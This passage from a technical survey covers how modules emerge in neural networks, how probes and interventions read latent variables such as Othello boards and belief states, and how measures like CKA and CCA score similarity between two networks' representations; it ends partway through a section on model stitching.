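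The high score somewhat overstates the division of labor. The outputs were separate by design, so the weights near them could easily divide along the same lines. Accuracy was the share of correct binary digits, so even guessing would produce a substantial score. In a variant of the experiment that gave extra weight to one calculation during training, a subnetwork's relative accuracy on its own calculation was at best about 0.16 to 0.19 higher than its average on the others.

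Shi and colleagues also connected the extracted subnetworks in new ways without retraining. They computed $a(a+b)$ both by passing the addition subnetwork's result to the multiplication subnetwork and by combining $a^2$ and $ab$. With strong L1 penalties, both methods performed at least as well as the full network. The subnetworks can therefore be reused, but here the researchers connected them. The trained network still had a separate set of weights for $a(a+b)$, so the experiment doesn't show that it reused addition internally, which is what Csordás and colleagues had tested for.

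In Filan and colleagues' pruned digit classifiers, by contrast, an L1 penalty left the wiring less clustered than in shuffled copies. Those networks had a single task without obvious sub-tasks, and the n-cut measures wiring, whereas Shi and colleagues measured function. A penalty on connections may therefore help parts of a network specialize when the task has distinct sub-tasks, without making the network as a whole more clustered.

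### Noise in the activations

In earlier work, logic networks that had to compute reliably despite random errors evolved toward modular solutions. Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, asked whether noisy activations would have the same effect in networks trained by gradient descent. They were motivated by real neurons, whose firing varies more when they are more active.

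Their network had four inputs, four outputs and three hidden layers of 32 units. Each output was a different nonlinear function of a single input, so a perfectly modular solution existed. During training they added random noise to each activation $h$, with variance proportional to $|h|^\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0$ the noise variance is the same for all units. At $\alpha = 1$ the noise resembles the Poisson statistics of neurons, and at $\alpha = 2$ its standard deviation is proportional to $|h|$.

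The test for modules compared the incoming weights of the units in each layer, ignoring signs, and computed the eigenvalues of a matrix much like the one used in the normalized cut. Each separate group of units gives one eigenvalue near 0 and the rest lie near 1, so four modules should produce a large gap between the fourth and fifth eigenvalues. A pronounced gap appeared there for $\alpha = 1$ and $\alpha = 2$ but not for $\alpha = 0$. A linear network trained with $\alpha = 2$ to copy its four inputs also stayed densely mixed.

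The explanation lies in the average extra error that the noise causes. For one hidden layer, it is

$$\Delta L = \sigma^2 \sum_j |h_j|^\alpha \sum_k W_{kj}^2,$$

where $\sigma$ sets the strength of the noise, $h_j$ is the activation of hidden unit $j$, and $W_{kj}$ is its weight to output $k$. Each unit's noise counts in proportion to its squared outgoing weights. Applied to the separate and mixed pairs of units above, and leaving out $\sigma^2$, the formula gives these average costs:

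| Noise and network | Inputs | Separate units | Mixed units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant ($\alpha = 0$) | Any | 2 | 2 |
| Proportional ($\alpha = 2$), linear | Independent, uniform from −1 to 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Poisson-like ($\alpha = 1$), linear | One input is 1, the other 0 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Proportional ($\alpha = 2$), units kept above zero | Independent, uniform from −1 to 1 | 2.67 | 4.67 |

Constant noise amounts to an L2 penalty on the weights, which doesn't distinguish the two versions. In a linear network, proportional noise doesn't distinguish them either, because mixed units vary exactly as much as separate ones. The third row is an exception for linear networks. Qian and colleagues confirmed this exception in a simulation with four inputs, only one of them active at a time. The last row gives one reason ReLU units change the result. A unit needs an added constant to carry values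 from −1 to 1 without the ReLU cutting off the negative ones, and a mixed unit needs a larger constant because its values reach further below zero.

As Qian and colleagues increased the noise, the networks became more modular but less accurate. They therefore removed the noise and used the cost formula as a penalty, summed over layers, which also produced modules. Penalizing activity alone did too, but it left many units permanently inactive. Networks with tanh or sigmoid units, whose outputs level off, were less modular than those with ReLU units.

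Dropout works like proportional noise because it removes a unit's whole activation, which disturbs units with larger activations more. The networks became modular with a dropout rate of 5%, but not with an L2 penalty. This may explain Filan and colleagues' surprising finding that dropout increased clustering in their image classifiers, though nobody had built separate channels into those tasks.

Qian and colleagues also gave the network tasks that required some mixing. In one version, it had to combine two of the inputs before applying the four functions, and in another, it had to combine two of the functions' results afterwards. With their penalty, the network mixed the channels only in its first layer in the first version and only in its last layer in the second, so the penalty still allowed the mixing that the task required.

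Finding modules takes a lot of data, however. To learn that an output does not depend on an input, the network needs examples that lie close together in all inputs, to isolate each input's effect. If about $m$ examples are enough for one input, then $D$ inputs need on the order of $D\,m^D$. With $m = 10$, that is 40,000 examples for four inputs and 800 million for eight. The experiments also showed exponential growth. A network with the division into modules built in would need only about $m$ examples.

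### Energy and the range of the variables

The larger constant for mixed units also helps explain which variables a network separates. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (2024) studies networks whose activations can't be negative and that keep their total activity low. According to the paper, such a network separates or mixes variables depending on whether they reach all combinations of their extreme values, not on whether they are statistically independent.

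Suppose two variables each run from −1 to 1, with an average of 0, and all four corners of the square occur. Separate units need an added constant of 1 each. Mixed units need $\sqrt{2}$ each, because the sum of the variables can fall to −2. The constants add 2 to the average squared activity in the separate version and 4 in the mixed one. The rest is the same in both, so the separate version has the lower total. This remains true if the variables are strongly correlated, as long as each corner occurs occasionally, because the most extreme values determine the constants.

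Now suppose the corners never occur and the values evenly fill a diamond, $|s_1| + |s_2| \leq 1$. The variables are uncorrelated, but their sum never falls below −1. The mixed units therefore need constants of only 0.71, which add 1 to the average squared activity, less than keeping the variables separate would add. A network can therefore mix uncorrelated variables if they never take extreme values together.

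The paper proves that the optimal representation separates the variables if every combination of their extreme values occurs. The basic theorem covers one-dimensional variables and a particular measure of activity, and the paper extends the conclusion to other measures and to variables such as angles. But the theorem describes the best representation when energy use is penalized, and training doesn't always reach it. The data requirement that Qian and colleagues found is one possible obstacle.

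*The Dragon Hatchling* (Kosowski, Uznański et al., 2025) reports a highly modular graph of neurons in a language model with sparse, positive activations. This fits the energy argument, but the model's architecture differs from a standard transformer in several other ways, so the result doesn't show whether the sparse, positive activations caused the modularity.

### Competition between groups

Researchers can also divide a layer into groups before training, so that training determines only what each group does. Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, split one layer of an image classifier into four groups. For each image, the group with the highest total activation stays on and the other three are set to zero. Of the four, only the active group learns from the classification error on that image, so it is trained to work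 without the others. Training also adds two terms to the error, neither of which uses the image's label. One rewards a clear winner for each image, and the other rewards equal use of the groups across images, since otherwise one group might win every time.

They compared this method with standard training and with a penalty from Golechha and colleagues that concentrates the weights inside preset groups. The last column of the table gives the mutual information between an image's class and its most active group, which measures how much you can tell about the class from the group. With four groups, it can't exceed 1.39.

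| Data | Training | Accuracy | Information about the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-100 | Standard | 58.8% | 0.036 |
| ImageNet-100 | Clustered weights | 57.7% | 0.049 |
| ImageNet-100 | Competition | 57.8% | 0.649 |
| CIFAR-100 | Standard | 47.8% | 0.114 |
| CIFAR-100 | Clustered weights | 49.0% | 0.139 |
| CIFAR-100 | Competition | 48.9% | 0.493 |

Rossigneux and Haroun write that clustering the weights damages accuracy and doesn't give the groups a meaning. Their results support only the second claim. Clustering lowered accuracy by about one percentage point on ImageNet-100, about as much as their own method did, and didn't lower it on CIFAR-100. But it barely increased the information the groups carried about the class, which agrees with Béna and Goodman's finding that separate wiring doesn't ensure separate functions. Under competition, classes from the same broad category, such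 as dogs or vehicles, shared a group about three times as often as expected by chance.

Removing groups gave weaker evidence for the specialized roles. Rossigneux and Haroun assigned each class to the group it activated most often, removed one group at a time, and compared the damage to that group's own classes with the damage to all others. In the layer from the table, the difference was 11.0 percentage points under competition and 10.6 under standard training. In the next layer, competition made the groups more important to their own classes, and the differences were 18.2 and about 6.8 points. Competition also spread the classes more evenly among the groups.

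Mixture-of-experts models use the same idea on a larger scale, usually with a small trained router that picks the experts for each input. This saves computation but doesn't guarantee that an expert will have a recognizable function. Rossigneux and Haroun also tested a learned router on ImageNet-100. With four groups, the router came close to their method in accuracy (57.6%) and in information about the class (0.50). With 16 groups, it reached only 51.0% accuracy, against 56.8% for competition without a router. This comparison used a small image classifier, so it is weak evidence about experts in large language models.

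Built-in boundaries can help a network generalize when they match the task. Qian and colleagues trained networks on a bell-shaped function of two inputs, using only points where both inputs had the same sign. Networks with a separate channel for each input usually gave the right values where the signs differed, while fully connected networks had much larger errors there. But two or three of the 20 networks with separate channels learned a different function that fitted the training data equally well.

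### Activity before wiring

Tomoda and colleagues studied when each kind of separation appears. They trained a recurrent network of 40 units to remember two independent bits, each switched on or off by brief pulses. They split the units into halves and penalized the mutual information between the halves, which a second network estimated during training. The penalty pushed the halves to carry different information but didn't specify which half should store which bit.

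Without the penalty, the network learned the task in all 20 runs, but most units responded to both bits, so two independent memories were not enough to produce modules. With the penalty, the network also learned the task in every run, and in a typical run each half specialized in one bit. Tomoda and colleagues computed the modularity score $Q$ separately for the correlations between the units' activities and for the weights between them. With the penalty, the score for activity averaged 0.30, compared with about −0.02 without it, while the score for the weights averaged only 0.11.

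The wiring became clearly modular in only 10 of the 20 runs. In these runs, the activity score rose rapidly within the first 300 training steps, and the wiring score rose more gradually afterwards. In the failed run that Tomoda and colleagues examined in detail, one half of the network handled both bits and the other had lost most of its connections. A half that produces little except noise shares almost no information with the other half, so this arrangement also satisfies the penalty.

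Tomoda and colleagues conclude that functional specialization precedes and probably drives the change in wiring. But their penalty acts directly on activity and affects the weights only through activity, so their method would be expected to produce this order. The same order may not hold in networks trained with an L1 penalty, which acts directly on the weights.

A second task, separating two mixed chaotic signals, helps explain the delay. Removing the L2 penalty left the activity score at 0.38 but lowered the wiring score from 0.09 to 0.01. Qian and colleagues showed that the L2 penalty alone doesn't favor separation. But once the halves do different jobs, it can shrink connections between them that no longer help with the task.

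### Causes at work in large models

Developers usually train large language models on a shuffled mixture of many kinds of text. The model therefore trains on many tasks with shared sub-problems at once, rather than switching between tasks as in Kashtan and Alon's experiments. The closest equivalent to a connection cost is usually weight decay, which works much like an L2 penalty and is among the weaker causes of modules in these experiments. An L1 penalty on the weights is not standard.

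Dropout would add the right kind of noise, but many recent models are trained without it. Random batches add noise to the weight updates, not the activations, so Qian and colleagues' argument doesn't cover that noise. Standard training also doesn't explicitly penalize activity. Competition between groups is common because many large models use mixtures of experts, but engineers define the groups in those models.

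## Reading latent variables with probes and interventions

Identifying a network's modules doesn't show which latent variables it represents. To test for a particular variable, researchers usually train a probe, a small model that predicts the variable from the network's activations.

### Fitting a probe

The researcher first freezes the network's weights, then runs many inputs through it and records the activation vector $h$ that one layer produces for each. Every vector comes with a label, the true value of the variable for that input. The researcher fits a linear classifier to most of these pairs and measures its accuracy on the rest. If the variable has $K$ possible values, the classifier is

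$$p(y \mid h) = \operatorname{softmax}(Ah + b),$$

where $A$ has one row of weights for each value, $b$ is a list of $K$ constants, and the softmax function turns the $K$ scores into probabilities. Each row of $A$ is a direction in activation space, so a linear probe looks for features in the sense used here.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) probed ELMo, a 2018 language model, for parts of speech. Each word in the text had one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or adjective. A linear probe on ELMo's first layer tagged 97.2% of words correctly.

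This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the probe may have learned the task itself. If the activations only identify the word, a large enough probe can memorize each word's usual tag, and it would do so on any layer that preserves the word's identity. The network may also carry the variable without using it. The spare hidden unit added to network A in the first section carried $100x_1$ and had no effect on the output, yet a probe could read $x_1$ from it perfectly.

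### Measuring what the probe adds

Hewitt and Liang invented control tasks to measure how much a probe can memorize. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so "pizza" might always count as a verb. Because the tags are random, a probe can get them right only by memorizing them word by word. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. The table also includes an untrained network, which has random weights but receives ELMo's trained word vectors as input.

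| Representation | Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | Linear | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | Linear | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| ELMo, first layer | One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The larger probe was 0.1 percentage points more accurate on the real task but could memorize almost all of the random tags. Shrinking its hidden layer to 10 units raised its selectivity to 16.6 and barely reduced its accuracy.

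A probe for grammar is only slightly more accurate on ELMo's second layer than on the untrained network, which could suggest that training added almost no information about grammar. Hewitt and Liang attribute the small gap to word identity, which is easy to read from the untrained network and which the probe relies on there. Word identity is harder to recover from the second layer, so the probe must be using something else on that layer.

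Selectivity also has a weakness, because a control score depends on the representation as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) makes this objection after finding that control accuracy dropped substantially when a random network replaced the trained one. In Hewitt and Liang's results, the same linear probe scores from 65% to 76% on the control task, depending on the representation.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how hard it is to reach a given accuracy. Suppose a sender knows all the labels and a receiver has only the activations. The sender transmits the first $t_1$ labels without any compression. Both sides then train the same probe on those labels, use its predictions to compress the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. The total length in bits is

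$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\!\left(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid h_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\right),$$

where $p_{\theta_i}$ is the probe trained on the first $t_i$ labels. For 1,000 yes-or-no labels, suppose that 10 examples are enough for a probe to give every right answer a probability of 0.99. The first 10 labels cost 10 bits and the other 990 cost about 14, or 24 in total. A probe that is useless until it has seen 500 examples needs about 507 bits, although it ends up equally accurate.

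In ELMo's bottom layer, which holds word vectors without context, the larger type of probe was more accurate on the control task, which uses random tags (96.3%), than on parts of speech (93.7%). But the description length was 302 kilobits for the random tags and 173 for the real ones. In a separate comparison on a larger set of texts, ELMo's first layer had an accuracy of 97.8% and a description length of 192 kilobits, compared with 95.7% and 294 kilobits for random weights. Description length therefore separates real tags from random tags, and trained weights from random weights, much more clearly than accuracy does.

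All these methods test for categories that the researcher has chosen. In *Asking without Telling*, Michael, Botha and Tenney (2020) trained a probe only on a yes-or-no question, such as whether a phrase names an entity, and had it sort the positive cases into up to 32 groups that were not defined in advance. The groups separated people from other entities in ELMo, but combined people with countries and nationalities in BERT, another language model. A standard probe might well detect "person" in both models and miss this difference.

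### Changing the variable

A short code doesn't show that the network uses the variable. To test that, the researcher changes the activations along the probed direction and checks whether the output changes to match the new value. In network A, the input (3, 1) gives the output (6, 3) and sets the spare unit to 300. Changing the spare unit to 500, as if $x_1$ were 5, leaves the output at (6, 3). Changing the first hidden unit to 5 gives (10, 3), the correct output for $x_1 = 5$.

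In large networks, almost any big enough edit changes something, so a good experiment tests for a specific predicted change and compares the result with the effects of same-sized edits in random directions. An edit may also produce activations that never occur in normal use. If such an edit has the predicted effect, it shows that later layers respond to the variable, but not necessarily that they rely on it for ordinary inputs.

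### The Othello experiments

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. A move is legal if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change color. A list of moves therefore doesn't directly give the color of each disc. Li and colleagues (*Emergent World Representations*, 2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to continue such lists with legal moves, without ever showing it a board or the rules.

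Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. A nonlinear probe was highly accurate, but linear probes did poorly. When they edited the activations to represent a different board, the predicted moves changed to match, so the network was using its representation of the board to predict moves.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Nanda and colleagues labeled the same squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty", from the point of view of the player to move. With these labels, linear probes worked well. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that their accuracy rose from 90.8% in the first layer to 99.5% in the sixth. Interventions also became simpler, because adding the "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction for a square was enough to make the model predict the moves that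 would be legal on the altered board.

The difference arises because a disc's color depends on the product of two variables. Let $m$ be 1 for a disc that belongs to the player to move and −1 for an opponent's disc, and let $t$ be 1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's. The disc is black exactly when $mt = 1$. Suppose a linear score $am + bt + c$ were positive for black discs and negative for white ones. The scores for the two black cases, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), add up to $2c$, and so do the scores for the two white cases, so $c$ would have to be both positive and negative. No linear probe can therefore read color from $m$ and $t$, but a nonlinear probe can multiply them. A separate linear probe for each player's turns would also work, because $t$ is then constant.

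Representing discs as "my" and "your" suits the network's task, because the rule for legal moves is then the same for both players. When a linear probe fails, the network may still represent the variable in a different form. Two networks could therefore track the same board and still appear different if the probe's labels are badly chosen.

*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* extended the experiments to seven language models, including GPT-2, T5, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. It concludes that all of them learn the board layout and that their board features are highly similar. All seven are transformers, so this similarity is weak evidence about other designs. Researchers have also transferred probes between language models, which tests for a shared variable more directly.

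### Beliefs about a hidden process

In Othello, the moves determine the board exactly. More often, the evidence leaves some uncertainty about a latent variable, and the best a network can do is track probabilities. Suppose a hidden process is in state A or state B. State A emits the symbol 0 with probability 0.8, and state B with probability 0.2; otherwise they emit 1. After each symbol, the process switches state with probability 0.1. An observer who starts with even odds and sees a 0 should put the probability of A at 0.74. A second 0 raises it to 0.84, but a 1 would lower it to 0.43. In general, the belief $\eta$, a list of probabilities for the hidden states, changes after a symbol $x$ according to

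$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}},$$

where $T^{(x)}$ holds the probabilities of emitting $x$ while moving from one state to another, and multiplying by $\mathbf{1}$ adds up the entries.

In *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues used this rule to predict a network's representation. They trained a transformer on the output of a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states. Each belief is a point in a triangle, and the beliefs for all possible sequences form a fractal. They could compute this fractal without looking at the network. They recorded activations in the residual stream, the running vector that each layer of a transformer reads and adds to, and looked for a linear map from these activations to the beliefs. The resulting two-dimensional picture closely resembled the fractal. *Constrained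 belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) notes that the same geometry appears in linear form in recurrent networks.

A theory that predicts a whole shape in advance is easier to refute than a claim that a probe can read a single label. But Mess3 is an easy case in one respect, because a network that predicts its next symbol accurately must carry the belief in some form. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) point out in *Transformers learn factored representations* that the next-symbol probabilities determine the belief in their test processes, which include Mess3. Finding the belief in linear form is still informative, because a transformer's last layer works with logarithms of probabilities rather than the probabilities themselves. A harder test would use hidden states that give the same probabilities for the next symbol but different probabilities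 for later ones.

### Independent factors in separate subspaces

The 2026 study examines hidden processes with several independent parts. If one part is in state A with probability 0.8 and another is in state C with probability 0.6, the probability of both is $0.8 \times 0.6 = 0.48$. The other combinations follow in the same way, so two numbers are enough to describe all four. The difference in size grows quickly with more parts. For five parts whose beliefs each need two dimensions, a joint representation of all combinations needs $3^5 - 1 = 242$ dimensions, while a factored one needs $5 \times 2 = 10$.

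Shai and colleagues ran five such processes in parallel and merged their outputs into a single symbol from a set of 432. A symbol such as "347" shows no sign of the five smaller ones it combines. The researchers trained a four-layer transformer with 120-dimensional activations to predict the next symbol. At the start of training, about 100 dimensions were needed to account for 95% of the variation in activations, but by the end only 11 were. This network was too narrow for the full joint representation, but networks with 480 dimensions gave similar results, so lack of space doesn't explain the preference for a smaller representation.

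Shai and colleagues next varied one process at a time while holding the other four fixed, which isolated the directions that each process affects. The five sets of directions had 14 dimensions when counted separately and 12 when combined. The two counts would be equal if the sets didn't overlap, so the sets are nearly but not exactly separate. The separation begins in the vectors that the network assigns to the symbols, before any attention or feed-forward block.

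Surprisingly, the networks first favored a factored representation even when the processes didn't factor perfectly. The experimenters replaced some symbols with random ones. An observer can't tell whether a symbol is genuine, and a genuine symbol carries information about all five processes, so the observer's beliefs about them become correlated. A factored representation then loses some predictive information. The networks still settled on about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps at every noise level, and used more later only if the noise was high. With 20% random symbols, they stayed close to the factored form. Shai and colleagues call this an inductive bias, a preference that a learner has before the data force a choice. It may partly reflect the order of learning, since beliefs about single processes could provide most of the early improvement in prediction. Simple recurrent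 networks and LSTMs, which are recurrent networks with a more elaborate memory, also tended toward the factored form, but less cleanly at larger sizes.

Each of these subspaces is a module made of directions and holds one latent variable. Training used no weight decay, so a penalty on connections can't explain them. The result also contrasts with Kumar and colleagues' disorderly skull network, though this network learned from varied sequences rather than a single image. But the evidence is geometric. Showing that the subspaces are functional modules would require changing the belief in one of them and checking that only the predictions for the corresponding process change.

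### Testing whether a world model is coherent

In this literature, a world model is a representation of an environment's states and the rules that connect them. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa et al., 2024) proposed tests based on the idea that two histories leading to the same state should allow the same continuations. One of the networks tested had been trained on taxi routes through Manhattan. Almost all of its turns were legal, but the street map reconstructed from its outputs contained many impossible streets, and it failed far more often when forced to take detours.

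A later method from Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tests how a network learns new tasks. They give each state, such as an Othello board, a random label of 0 or 1. They then fine-tune the network on a small sample of labeled inputs, record its predictions for other inputs, and repeat the process with new labels. If the network learns in terms of boards, two lists of moves that lead to the same board should get the same prediction. R-IB, the inductive bias toward respecting state, measures this. D-IB, the bias toward distinguishing state, is high if different boards often get different predictions. A network that always gave the same answer would score perfectly on R-IB but fail on D-IB. On both scales, 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

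Vafa and colleagues compared untrained networks with networks trained to predict the next move. They used Othello and a simple world in which an agent moves along a line of five positions. Mamba is a newer type of sequence model that, like a recurrent network, carries a running state.

| Network | Pretraining | Line: R-IB | Line: D-IB | Othello: R-IB | Othello: D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | None | 0.268 | 0.742 | 0.708 | 0.843 |
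| Transformer | Next move | 0.483 | 0.677 | 0.703 | 0.624 |
| LSTM | None | 0.456 | 0.718 | 0.438 | 0.681 |
| LSTM | Next move | 0.782 | 0.921 | 0.563 | 0.610 |
| Mamba | None | 0.260 | 0.771 | 0.303 | 0.929 |
| Mamba | Next move | 0.571 | 0.866 | 0.682 | 0.728 |

Pretraining generally helped on the line. On Othello, it did not make the transformer better at respecting boards, and it made it worse at distinguishing them. Vafa and colleagues found that the networks tended to group together different boards that had the same legal moves. When they fine-tuned a network to predict the board, it often got squares wrong but still produced a board with the right legal moves.

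A low D-IB is compatible with the Othello probes, which read nearly every square. If each square has its own direction, two boards that differ in a single square will have similar activations, so a network fine-tuned on a few examples will tend to give them the same label. An imperfect R-IB is harder to reconcile with the probes, because it means that the order of the moves affects what the network learns even when the board is the same. The network thus represents the board among other things, and it doesn't generalize from the board alone.

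### Uneven use and absence

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found that the taxi network contains an accurate map of Manhattan. For 99.6% of intersections, they could tell from the activations, with at least 90% accuracy, whether the taxi was there. They then edited the activations to represent the taxi as being next to its destination, and checked whether the next turn took it there. This worked at least once for 99.3% of the intersections they could test, which was all they required to count an intersection as a success. For 76.6% of streets, injecting representations of an intersection and a turn activated the correct next intersection more strongly than any other.

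The errors come from interference between the network's signals for different intersections. It stores 4,516 intersections in superposition, with 90% of their variation in 244 dimensions. Its signal for the current position weakens on long routes far from the destination, which are very rare in training, and overlapping signals for other intersections can then lead it to predict an illegal turn. When Beckmann and colleagues removed this interference or strengthened the correct signal, using random edits of the same size as controls, most of the probability of illegal turns usually disappeared. In all 146 pairs of routes they examined from the 2024 test of shared continuations, the network located the taxi correctly at the end of both routes, including in the 94 pairs that failed the test.

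In the taxi network, intersections with the same legal turns also have similar representations, much like the grouping of Othello boards. This grouping exists alongside a detailed map, so such a grouping doesn't show that a network lacks the finer variable. It also makes many position errors harmless, because a turn that is legal at the wrong intersection is often legal at the right one too.

A variable can also be active only for some kinds of input. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) calls this a local world model and speculates that general-purpose systems may have nothing more complete. A network can therefore fail on one kind of input and still use the variable on another. But explaining a failure by saying that the variable was inactive requires evidence from inside the network, as in the taxi case, because otherwise the same explanation could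 excuse any failure.

Latent variables are more plausibly absent in a model of planetary orbits. Vafa and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on simulated solar systems, and it predicted positions almost perfectly ($R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit). They then fine-tuned it to predict gravitational forces and searched for a formula that matched its answers. The search produced a different nonsensical law for each sample of solar systems.

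*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the problem to the input format. The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, so it had to learn from data which symbols stand for neighboring positions. A linear probe on its symbol vectors recovered the coordinates with an $R^2$ of only about 0.86. Coordinates this imprecise are a poor basis for calculating distances and therefore forces, though the vectors might hold more information about position that a linear probe misses. In smaller experiments, doubling the number of symbols required about 2.2 times as much data to learn the coordinates equally well.

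Liu and colleagues then gave transformers continuous coordinates and added noise to the training inputs to make their predictions more stable. The networks' representations depended on how many past positions they were given. Networks given a long history fitted an ellipse to the orbit, as Kepler did, while those given only the most recent positions represented Newtonian forces. Both variables help predict the same orbits, so even an accurate network may not represent the one a physicist would look for.

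## How similarity between two networks' representations is scored

A probe tests for a variable that the researcher has chosen. To compare two networks without choosing a variable, researchers run both on the same $n$ inputs, record the activations of one layer from each, and score how similar the two sets are. The first set is a table $X$ with one row per input and one column for each of the layer's $d_x$ units, and the second is a table $Y$ with $n$ rows and $d_y$ columns. Researchers center both tables by subtracting each column's average. Rows in the same position come from the same input, but columns in the same position need not correspond, because the order of the units is arbitrary. A useful score must therefore be unaffected by some differences between the tables, and the common measures vary in which differences those are.

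### Five measures

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds one direction in each representation such that the two readings correlate as strongly as possible across the inputs. It then finds a second pair of directions, uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The resulting correlations $\rho_1, \rho_2, \ldots$ are the singular values of

$$\Sigma_{XX}^{-1/2}\,\Sigma_{XY}\,\Sigma_{YY}^{-1/2},$$

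where $\Sigma_{XY} = X^\top Y/(n-1)$ holds the covariances between units of the two networks, and $\Sigma_{XX}$ and $\Sigma_{YY}$ hold those within each network. A common score is the mean correlation, $\frac{1}{r}\sum_{i=1}^{r} \rho_i$, with $r$ the smaller of the two widths. Any invertible linear map of either representation leaves it unchanged, including the mixing that turned network A into network C in the first section. Morcos and colleagues, in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation* (2018), consider this apt for neural networks, because a layer's output usually goes through a map of this kind before the network uses it again.

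Procrustes distance allows only rotations and reflections. It turns one cloud of points until it fits the other as well as possible and measures what remains:

$$d(X, Y) = \min_{Q}\, \lVert X - YQ \rVert_F,$$

where $Q$ is any rotation or reflection and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Perfect agreement gives 0. The distance ignores overall scale only if one first divides each table by its own norm.

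Kornblith and colleagues proposed centered kernel alignment (CKA) for comparing networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019). Its linear form is

$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F} = \frac{\langle XX^\top,\, YY^\top\rangle}{\lVert XX^\top\rVert_F\,\lVert YY^\top\rVert_F}.$$

In the second version, $XX^\top$ is the table of inner products between all pairs of inputs in the first network, and CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two networks' tables. CKA runs from 0 to 1. It doesn't change when either network's representation is rotated, reflected or uniformly rescaled, but it can change when a representation is stretched along only some directions.

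Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience. For each network, the researcher lists the dissimilarities between all pairs of inputs, such as their Euclidean distances, and then correlates the two lists, usually by rank:

$$\text{RSA}(X, Y) = \text{corr}\big(\text{rank}(D_X),\, \text{rank}(D_Y)\big).$$

With ranks, any change that keeps the order of the dissimilarities leaves the score alone. Mutual nearest-neighbor overlap (mKNN) ignores even more. If $N_X(i)$ is the set of the $k$ inputs closest to input $i$ in the first network, and $N_Y(i)$ the same for the second, then

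$$\text{mKNN}(X, Y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N_X(i) \cap N_Y(i)|}{k}.$$

Only membership in the neighbor sets counts. Exact distances don't matter, and neither does the arrangement of inputs that are far apart.

A similarity score can ignore too many differences. Mutual information, for example, ignores every invertible transformation, linear or not. Kornblith and colleagues note that in a network whose layers are all invertible, the mutual information between any two layers equals the entropy of the input, so it can't distinguish the layers. They also report that CKA, unlike CCA, finds consistent relationships between the layers of image classifiers trained from different starting points. But CKA may ignore too much as well. Shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way counts as a rotation of the input, so it leaves CKA unchanged even though it destroys the spatial structure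 that a convolutional network relies on.

### Stretching a rectangle

Four points are enough to show how much the measures' scores can differ. Suppose the first network places four inputs at the corners of a rectangle, $(\pm5, \pm4)$, and the second places them at the same corners after one of the changes below. The Procrustes distances are for tables scaled to norm 1, RSA uses ranked Euclidean distances, and mKNN uses one neighbor.

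| Change in the second network | Corners | CCA | Procrustes distance | CKA | RSA | mKNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double the size | $(\pm10, \pm8)$ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Triple the width | $(\pm15, \pm4)$ | 1 | 0.41 | 0.88 | 1 | 1 |
| Raise the height by half | $(\pm5, \pm6)$ | 1 | 0.20 | 0.92 | 0.5 | 0 |

CCA stays at its maximum throughout, because stretching an axis is an invertible linear map. CKA falls. When the two representations differ only in the lengths of their axes, CKA is the cosine between their lists of variances, so tripling the width gives

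$$\frac{25 \cdot 225 + 16 \cdot 16}{\sqrt{25^2 + 16^2}\,\sqrt{225^2 + 16^2}} \approx 0.88.$$

The drop can be much larger in more dimensions. If a representation has $d$ axes of equal variance, stretching one of them further and further brings its CKA with the original down toward $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is 0.1 for 100 axes.

CKA and mKNN rank the two stretches in opposite orders. Tripling the width lowers CKA more, but every corner keeps its nearest neighbor, the one directly above or below it. Raising the height by half barely affects CKA, but it makes the vertical sides longer than the horizontal ones, so all four corners change nearest neighbors. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026), which orders such criteria by strength, notes that changing all distances without changing their order leaves every neighbor set intact and can still lower CKA. Two studies of the same networks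 can therefore reach different conclusions without either making a mistake, if one uses CKA and the other uses mKNN.

### Joining two networks

Model stitching tests whether one network can use another's representation. The researcher takes the early layers of network B, the sender, and the late layers of network A, the receiver, freezes both, and trains only a simple map $s$ between them. If $r$ is the sender's representation, $A_{>\ell}$ the part of A after layer $\ell$, and $L$ the error on some task, then the stitching penalty is

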